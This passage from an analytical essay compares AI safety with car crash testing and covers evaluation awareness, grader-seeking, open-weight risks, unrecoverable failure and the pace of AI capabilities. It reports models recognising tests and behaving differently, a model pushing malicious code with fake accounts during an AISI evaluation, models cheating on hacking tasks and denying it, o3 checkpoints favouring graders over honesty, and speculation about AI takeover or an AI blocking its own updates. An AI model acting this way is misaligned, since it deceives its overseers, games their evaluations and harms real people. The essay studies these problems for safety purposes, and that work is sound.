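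IIHS engineers crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The damage reached 33 centimetres further into the RAV4's cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door came open.

Inspecting the cars could not replace crash-testing them. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only two of the seven cars looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical but still did much worse on the passenger's side, probably because Subaru had used stronger or thicker metal on one side only.

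The makers had not cheated, since the institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. But passengers needed the protection too, and more than 1,600 people in the right front seat died in frontal crashes in 2014. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that the institute responded by requiring a good or acceptable passenger-side result for its top award from the 2018 model year. Almost every vehicle the institute tests now earns a good rating on both sides. The ratings also reflect safety on the road, where the institute's researchers found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

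Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in the United States from 2009. It sold diesel cars with engine software that detected an official test from signs such as a steering wheel that never moved. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road. The cars passed laboratory tests for years. Then researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen carried out a recall that didn't fix the problem, and it confessed in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

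The institute found the weak side of the SUVs by crash-testing that side, and the university's researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars outside the laboratory. People who test AI can copy both methods. But engineers wrote Volkswagen's cheating instructions on purpose, so computer scientists could later find them in the engine software, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. When a language model learns to recognise tests, there may be no instruction that someone wrote on purpose, and so nobody to charge for it.

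### Accidents and attackers

Engineers distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against people who mean harm. Crash safety engineering deals almost entirely with accidents. Much of AI safety is security, because its safeguards face adversarial pressure, meaning that someone or something adapts to defeat them.

Unlike icy roads, people who attack an AI model can learn from their attempts. If a car's brakes fail in one icy stop out of 100, a driver who makes 100 such stops has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure, but that failure doesn't make the next stop any more dangerous. Suppose a filter on an AI model misses one in 100 differently worded attempts to get help with a weapon. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has the same 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and after 300 attempts the chance is 95 per cent.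 An attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every time and pass it on to others, so the average miss rate of one in 100 no longer describes how the filter performs against them.

A 5-point change in score, like the small shifts that Stanovsky and colleagues found, hardly matters to someone who phrases a request without thinking about it, but it matters more to someone looking for the wording that gets an answer.

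When a carmaker announces that a brake hose may crack, owners who ignore the notice are in no more danger than before. Announcing a software flaw, however, shows attackers where to look, which puts site owners who don't install the fix in more danger.

PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, went through this in October 2026. On 21 October the project released fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would be quicker than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attacks had succeeded against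 decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation, according to its article *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The project could hardly have kept the flaws secret for good, since site owners have to hear of a fix before they can install it.

Cars do have some adversaries. Many Hyundai and Kia models sold in the United States lacked an electronic immobiliser, and from about 2021 videos on social media showed people how to steal them. Thefts rose sharply, and by February 2023 NHTSA had linked them to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. In this case, publicity made a car's weakness more dangerous. The makers responded as software companies do, with a free update for about eight million vehicles. But theft accounts for a small part of the danger from cars, while misuse is one of the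 main dangers of AI.

A published jailbreak can spread as fast as news of a software flaw. But many site owners had to install the PHP fix themselves, whereas an AI company can block a jailbreak for every customer at once, unless it has published the model's weights.

### Models that recognise a test

A car can't ordinarily detect that it is being tested, but a driver can, and a learner may drive carefully for the examiner and speed the next day. Language models have acquired a similar ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but a model that is good at interpreting text can often detect that a situation looks artificial without being programmed to do so.

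Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect performance gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

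Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so their scores don't show how often the idea comes up unprompted. Developers have measured that by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, or by looking for signs of the idea in its internal computations.

| Model | Measure | Share of test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models before Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model mentions a test | 1–3% |
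| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model mentions a test | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |

The first two rows come from *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The others come from Anthropic's November 2026 system card, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The two measures can't be joined into one trend, and results on even a single measure depend heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic results in which the share for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. The direction is fairly consistent, though. When Anthropic released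 Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier ones.

A figure of 43 per cent isn't necessarily alarming, because awareness can shape a choice for better or worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of which way the behaviour of Mythos 5.2 changes, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results in the same document.

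The studies that have measured the effect disagree. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how an agent responds to a warning or restriction. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of Volkswagen's cars, so a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

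Hsu and Arnesen then looked for the reason. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Giving the right purpose moved scores substantially in one direction, and giving a wrong one moved them substantially in the other. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect at work.

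In one small experiment, a model did behave better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may also fit with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added sentence told the model both that it was being tested and that the test was about behaviour.

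A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real developer, using fake accounts to press for its approval. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, and the investigators advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important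 evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

Newer models behaved better in these simulations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is improved training or the newer models' recognition that they were in a test. Crash engineers don't face this question, because when a redesigned car does better against the same barrier, they can inspect the steel and see that it held.

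Tests of ability have a similar problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. A score earned that way overstates how well the model does the task, though it also reveals an ability the test wasn't meant to measure.

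### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers who use reinforcement learning hope that a model learns to do what the score is supposed to measure, but it may learn something else that scores equally well. In one case, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the program learned to run to the right instead. A language model might similarly learn to do whatever its grader is likely to rate highly.

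This is hard to detect. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to create cases where what the grader rewards differs from what the developer intends.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with OpenAI's model o3. They used versions saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders preferred a compact way of writing a certain instruction in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred a longer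 way. The second copy read the reverse. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the compact form:

Grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the compact form) − (rate when the leadership prefers it)

If the first copy used the compact form in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points, which would mean the model favoured the grader. A model that favoured neither would show a gap near zero.

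The gap trended upwards from early versions to late ones. When the researchers set other authorities, such as users and the leadership, against each other, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

The researchers found the same thing with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion. This belief affected the early version much less.

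Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained one model to flatter users, another to flatter the grader and a third to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to flatter. The gap was 86 points for a model that another laboratory had trained to exploit flaws in scoring, compared with 33 for the unaltered model.

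These results show that ordinary training for ability can increase a model's tendency to aim for a grader's approval. They come from an older model without its safety training, so they don't show how strong that tendency is in the models now on sale. A model that aims for approval would do well in a test of honesty for that reason, and it might stop being honest where it predicts no grading. Training it on its failures might only teach it more about what graders look for. By contrast, when a crash test reveals a weak door pillar, the manufacturer strengthens it, and the stronger pillar also works outside the test.

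### What defenders can do

Security engineers have dealt with adversaries for decades. Besides layering their defences, they pay outsiders to find weaknesses, limit what an intruder can reach and repair flaws quickly. Such measures make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If a developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker facing the filter that misses one attempt in 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of success per account. Opening new accounts takes time and leaves traces. Banks use these methods to do business online under constant attack, and the web kept working despite the PHP flaws.

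This is a good answer for most misuse, though security engineering keeps losses tolerable and rarely eliminates them. A bank can refund a victim of card fraud, but if an attacker gets an AI to help make a dangerous pathogen, one success may be too many.

Researchers can also look inside a model, which comes close to reading Volkswagen's engine software and may reveal more than the model's answers do. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal computations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Anthropic has used the same idea on Claude Mythos Preview, measuring the model's unstated awareness of being tested and suppressing it to see what changed.

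This kind of reading is less certain, however. Hua and colleagues knew what they had put into their model and could check that they had dealt with it. When a model has picked up the habit by itself, nobody has a reliable answer to check against. Outside evaluators also need access to the model's internals, which companies don't always give. The other main source of evidence, what a model writes while it works, may be getting worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

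Varying the test worked on carmakers. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updated a free tool for auditing models' behaviour, adding 70 new scenarios and making the tests look more like real use. Making tests realistic takes effort, and they have to keep improving as models get better at spotting them. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what its developers intend. It saw so much awareness of testing that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

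AI developers can also test outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. The comparison by Hsu and Arnesen works much like the road measurements that caught Volkswagen, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This should work well for common failures, because millions of conversations a day provide plenty of evidence.

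Observing a model in ordinary use works less well for detecting rare and very serious misbehaviour. A diesel car emits exhaust on every journey, so a few trips with portable instruments were enough to expose Volkswagen. An AI model rarely gets the chance to do something catastrophic in ordinary use, and years of good conduct in answering emails are little evidence of what it would do with such a chance. Evaluators have to stage the opportunity, and a capable model is well placed to recognise that it is staged. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

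## Harm that cannot be undone

Some failures will get past every test and safeguard. This has happened millions of times with cars, and each time there were people left who could study the wreck and build a better car. The fourth condition is that AI failures also leave people who can study what went wrong and build a better system.

### Recoverable and unrecoverable failure

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk terminal if it would kill its victims or cripple them permanently, and endurable if they could recover or find ways to cope. In his examples, a fatal car crash is a terminal risk to one person, and the thinning of the ozone layer is an endurable risk to everyone. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin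 its prospects.

"Endurable" does not mean mild. Bostrom put a world war with conventional weapons in that class, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

One way to judge the comparison with cars is to ask what people can still do after a failure. A failure is recoverable if they can find out what went wrong, keep the harm from growing, and correct the product or the rules around it. It is unrecoverable if they permanently lose that ability, though some failures fall between the two.

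| Failure | What nobody can undo | What people can still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | The victim's death | The car, the road and the law |
| Fault in an AI model that a company runs on its own computers | Harm done before the fix | The model, for every customer |
| Dangerous ability in an open-weight model | The release | Later models, and defences against the existing copies |
| Permanent loss of human control | The loss of control | Nothing that the AI does not allow |

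### Why some people reject trial and error

Bostrom's list of hazards that people learned to manage by trial and error includes car accidents, along with poisonous foods, earthquakes and epidemics. These happened many times, so societies could adjust. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so he concluded that people have to foresee it and pay for prevention in advance. This is hard to dispute given his definitions, but the premise that new technologies could cause such a catastrophe needs support. One possible cause he gave was a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a computer to solve it.

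People who plan ahead may also prepare for the wrong disaster. Bostrom ranked the sudden ways humanity might die out, roughly by likelihood, and put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first. Almost 25 years later, nobody can build the self-replicating robots he had in mind. This doesn't make trial and error any better at handling extinction.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, contrasted AI with cars in *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), an essay carried by the radio station NHPR. People "messed up with cars and then invented seat belts", he wrote, but he considered this an awful strategy for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, where even one mistake is unacceptable. His model was the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before sending astronauts to the Moon.

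Yet Apollo's engineers also learned from a disaster. NASA redesigned the capsule after a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Nuclear weapons have had accidents too. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, but neither produced a nuclear explosion. Tegmark's argument therefore depends on superintelligent AI being capable of a mistake that leaves nobody able to correct it, and on preparation being good enough to prevent that mistake. This is a narrower premise than "no mistakes".

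In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes engineering as a loop in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He argues that this loop can break even without a sudden catastrophe. For example, if a manager pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they will write programs that fail silently. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever the raters fail to notice. People may also not know what to look for. He imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works and its owner publishes the plans, but somebody later realises that the design can be turned into a bomb.

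Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. The lead made engines run more smoothly, but the harm it did to the people who breathed it took decades to become clear. He assumes that the decisive faults in AI will stay hidden until it is too late to act. Leaded petrol only partly supports this, because its danger was less hidden than he suggests. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors publicly warned against the fuel the next year. Governments did eventually ban it, so the fault was found and corrected, but so slowly that many children suffered permanent harm.

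Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most demanding argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers can run experiments safely only before that point, but their methods have to work after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a colleague, Bob, for the job of national dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

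Researchers can try to trick a weaker AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to fall for this is not the AI they worry about. Their argument holds only if somebody builds an AI that could defeat humanity, the change in its situation is large enough to invalidate what researchers learned earlier, and researchers lack a theory good enough to predict its behavior despite that change. The last premise has the most support today, since nobody can predict in detail how a frontier model will behave.

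These writers recommend different policies. Bostrom wanted costly prevention, and Wentworth wanted researchers to concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails. Tegmark told PRI (2017) that stopping technology was impossible and that he didn't think people should try. Openparliament.ca records that he later proposed to Canadian members of parliament that companies should have to show independent experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Of the four arguments, only that of Yudkowsky and Soares leads directly to the conclusion that developers should stop building more advanced AI. A reader can agree that trial and error is unsafe for superintelligence and still prefer requiring proof of safety to a halt.

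### How small risks add up

Suppose each serious failure has a probability *p* of being unrecoverable, independently of the others. The chance of recovering from one failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of recovering from all of *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is unrecoverable is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each AI failure has a 0.1 per cent chance, independent of the others, of causing harm from which society cannot recover. Over 100 failures, the chance of at least one such harm is about 10 per cent. If the chance per failure is 1 per cent, it rises to about 63 per cent. A car crash has effectively no chance of causing harm of this kind, so the total chance stays effectively zero however many crashes occur.

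Nobody knows *p*, the chance that a given failure is unrecoverable, for AI, and a record of recoveries sets only a loose upper limit on it. Even 300 recoveries in a row would show only that *p* was probably below 1 per cent. If it were just below 1 per cent, at least one unrecoverable failure would still be more likely than not in the next 100 failures. The record would also come from weaker models than those still to come.

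*p* may change as models improve. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent, but engineers learn enough from each failure to cut it by a tenth. The total risk then levels off at about 10 per cent. Now suppose *p* starts at 0.1 per cent but grows by 3 per cent with each failure (0.1, then 0.103, and so on) because the models become more capable. After 100 failures the total risk is 46 per cent. Much of the dispute about trial and error is about whether learning lowers *p* faster than new abilities raise it.

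Failures may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all models share a hidden fault that makes any serious failure unrecoverable, and that without this fault every failure is recoverable. Each failure then has a 1 per cent chance of being unrecoverable, but a series of 100 failures also has only a 1 per cent chance of including an unrecoverable one. The formula would overstate the risk for the series by a factor of 63.

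Estimates of the total risk vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3 per cent. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on the wording of the question, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

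If the total risk came from 100 equally dangerous failures, the superforecasters' figure would imply a *p* of about 0.004 per cent, while a total risk of 90 per cent would imply about 2.3 per cent, roughly 600 times as high. This spread is a reason to distrust any confident value of *p*, including zero. The surveys also predate the models and incidents of 2026, and success at predicting elections or wars within a year or two is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. Anthropic's more recent estimate for misaligned models is "low", with no number given.

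### Weights that nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is already irreversible. The UK's AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open-weight models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Here "irreversible" refers to the models' availability, and society can still recover from most of what criminals do with them.

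Developers who want an open-weight model to come with a safeguard have to build it in before release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed material about hacking from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping the model's general programming skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

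| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. General programming skill is probably enough for much of hacking, so a developer can't remove all of the dangerous ability without also removing programming skill that customers want.

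Kimi K3's low ability gave more protection than its safeguards did. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British government evaluators found its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software. In 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone who builds on them starts from a model whose refusals had already failed.

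Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is far too large for a home computer, but a well-funded group could rent the hardware and train it on the hacking material that Moonshot, its developer, left out. If someone discovers a dangerous use next year that Moonshot never thought to test for, the company can fix its next model but not the copies people have already downloaded. Wentworth's fusion generator is a hypothetical example of the same problem.

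Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. This standard is relative, so as the best closed models improve, an open model can become much more dangerous and still meet it. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year after a new ability appears in closed models before it is permanently available to everyone.

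Publishing weights also helps defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack on its systems. Site owners can fix software flaws after attackers learn of them, so for hacking, the benefit to defenders may outweigh the help to attackers. The trade-off looks much worse for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, because people's vulnerability to it can't be fixed in half a year.

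### How many things have to go wrong

A catastrophe may need many failures in a row. Someone who wants to start a pandemic with an AI's help has to get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials, make the pathogen, spread it and outrun the public health response. If defenders fail to stop each of these five steps one time in ten, independently of the others, the attack succeeds one time in 100,000. A 2015 reply to Bostrom published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, argues that a disaster with many survivors is much more likely than one with none. Survivors might be able to rebuild and learn from it.

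This is a good reason to expect most failures to be recoverable, but it assumes that the barriers fail independently. A capable attacker, human or AI, works on all the barriers and can adapt when one holds. Carelessness can also disable several at once, as it did at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Defences around AI could also make failures easier to survive, as advocates of resilience argue. Better vaccines and offline backups help whether or not anyone understands the model that caused the harm. But defences don't always keep up with new threats. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Some propose using several superintelligent AIs to police one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that this scheme, too,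 would have to work the first time.

A failure can also disable the means of repairing it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could update its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI company can correct a hosted model overnight, but only while it still controls the computers the model runs on. It could no longer do so if the model copied itself elsewhere or blocked its updates.

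### Whether smaller failures give warning

The most important reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that dangerous behaviour should appear in weaker systems first. The discussion under *Irretrievability* includes several versions of this reply. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, points out that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people might catch AIs' attempts to take over and learn from them.

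An AI might have a reason to try to take over before it is likely to succeed. If it expects a more capable successor with different aims to replace it, a 10 per cent chance may be the best chance it will have. The attempt would probably fail, which would warn people. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* grants this point but adds that an AI with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a new situation.

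Part of Marks's prediction has come true. In 2026 agents disguised their actions and altered records, but clumsily enough that investigators caught them. Developers now have real examples to study, which they would lack if deception had appeared only in a system skilled enough to hide it.

Yudkowsky accepts that experience with weaker systems teaches something, but he questions whether it teaches enough. France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border, but Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest. French soldiers fought many battles in 1940, but France had only one chance to stop the invasion. Historical examples cannot show how much researchers will learn from weaker AI, as one commenter on *Irretrievability* complained, calling the disagreement quantitative. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* criticises the book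 for assuming a sharp threshold between ordinary AI and superintelligence. If abilities grow in small steps, each model resembles the last, and the jump into untested conditions is smaller. But the problem remains if developers take those steps too quickly to examine each one.

Warnings help only if someone acts on them. Gates told GeekWire that people in AI had for years named points where the industry would stop and think hard, such as when models made it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack. In August 2026 he said the industry was "in the process of crossing every single one". Some companies have responded with safeguards and delayed releases, but the industry has done less than it promised.

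Correcting a model can also make matters worse, because the training may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Anthropic has described an approach called Bumpers, in which researchers look for signs of misalignment, correct the training, and repeat until the signs disappear. The hypothesis is that this will take fairly few rounds. But the signs could disappear while the misalignment remains, just as Wentworth's software manager could see the error messages disappear while the bugs remained. To tell the difference, researchers need a measure that they did not use in the corrections, such as an examination of the model's internal computations.

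### What evidence would favour each side

Successful predictions would be good evidence that people can learn in time. Before training a more capable model, a developer could publish predictions of how it will behave in situations where earlier models misbehaved, and outsiders could check them. If the predictions kept coming true, including for kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model had shown, lessons would seem to carry over from one model to the next. It would also be evidence of learning if corrected faults did not return as models improved, and if companies stopped at the danger points they had named in advance.

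Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be stronger if corrections that worked on weaker models repeatedly failed on stronger ones, or if a dangerous behaviour was first discovered in a model that had already passed every test for it. For misuse, the worst sign would be an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen before governments had improved vaccines and the screening of DNA orders.

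All of this evidence would be indirect. Researchers can compare a model with its successor many times, but the only way to fully test how an AI behaves when it could defeat everyone is to put it in that position.

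## How fast the hazard grows and how fast rules arrive

The fifth condition is that fixes arrive in time. Even when society can recover from a failure, the harm continues until somebody fixes its cause, and a hazard that grows in the meantime can outgrow the fix. Musk and the California report both warned that AI changes much faster than cars did. By late 2026 there were measurements to compare, though they reflect AI's capabilities more directly than its dangers.

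### Half a century of similar crashes

The force of a crash depends mainly on a car's speed and weight, and the injuries depend on how much force a body can take. None of these has changed much since the first federal standards. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the average new car or light truck weighed about 4,060 pounds in 1975 and about 4,300 in 2022, a rise of 6 per cent. Many states allowed 70 miles an hour on their motorways in the late 1960s, and the highest limit in the country is now 85, on a toll road in Texas. Energy rises in proportion to weight and to the square of speed, so the average 2022 vehicle at 85 miles an hour has about 1.56 times the energy of the average 1975 vehicle at 70 (1.06 × (85/70)²).

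The human body has not changed. Since the 1970s, the federal rule on occupant protection has limited the deceleration of a test dummy's chest to 60 times gravity, and engineers still design to that limit.

A fix for one model year therefore kept working in the next. Carmakers still install Bohlin's three-point belt of 1959, with refinements such as a device that tightens it at the start of a crash. The belt even works against dangers that nobody foresaw in 1959, because a driver who crashes while reading a text message needs the same protection as one who crashes while lighting a cigarette.

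Traffic grew faster than the force of a crash did. The miles Americans drove doubled about every 11 years between 1921 and 1966, and have doubled about every 32 years since. Even at the faster rate, if a safeguard arrived nine years after its invention, the hazard would have grown by about three quarters in the meantime.

### How METR measures what models can do

METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon, expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

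Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

*b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. Task length is the time a human expert takes, which serves as a measure of difficulty, and an agent usually finishes much faster. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

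In a January update, METR (2026) calculated that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months, from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months since 2024.

The horizons have become hard to measure because the best models now complete most of the tasks. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements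 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The doubling time matters more than the horizons for judging whether rules can keep up, and it is also the more robust estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

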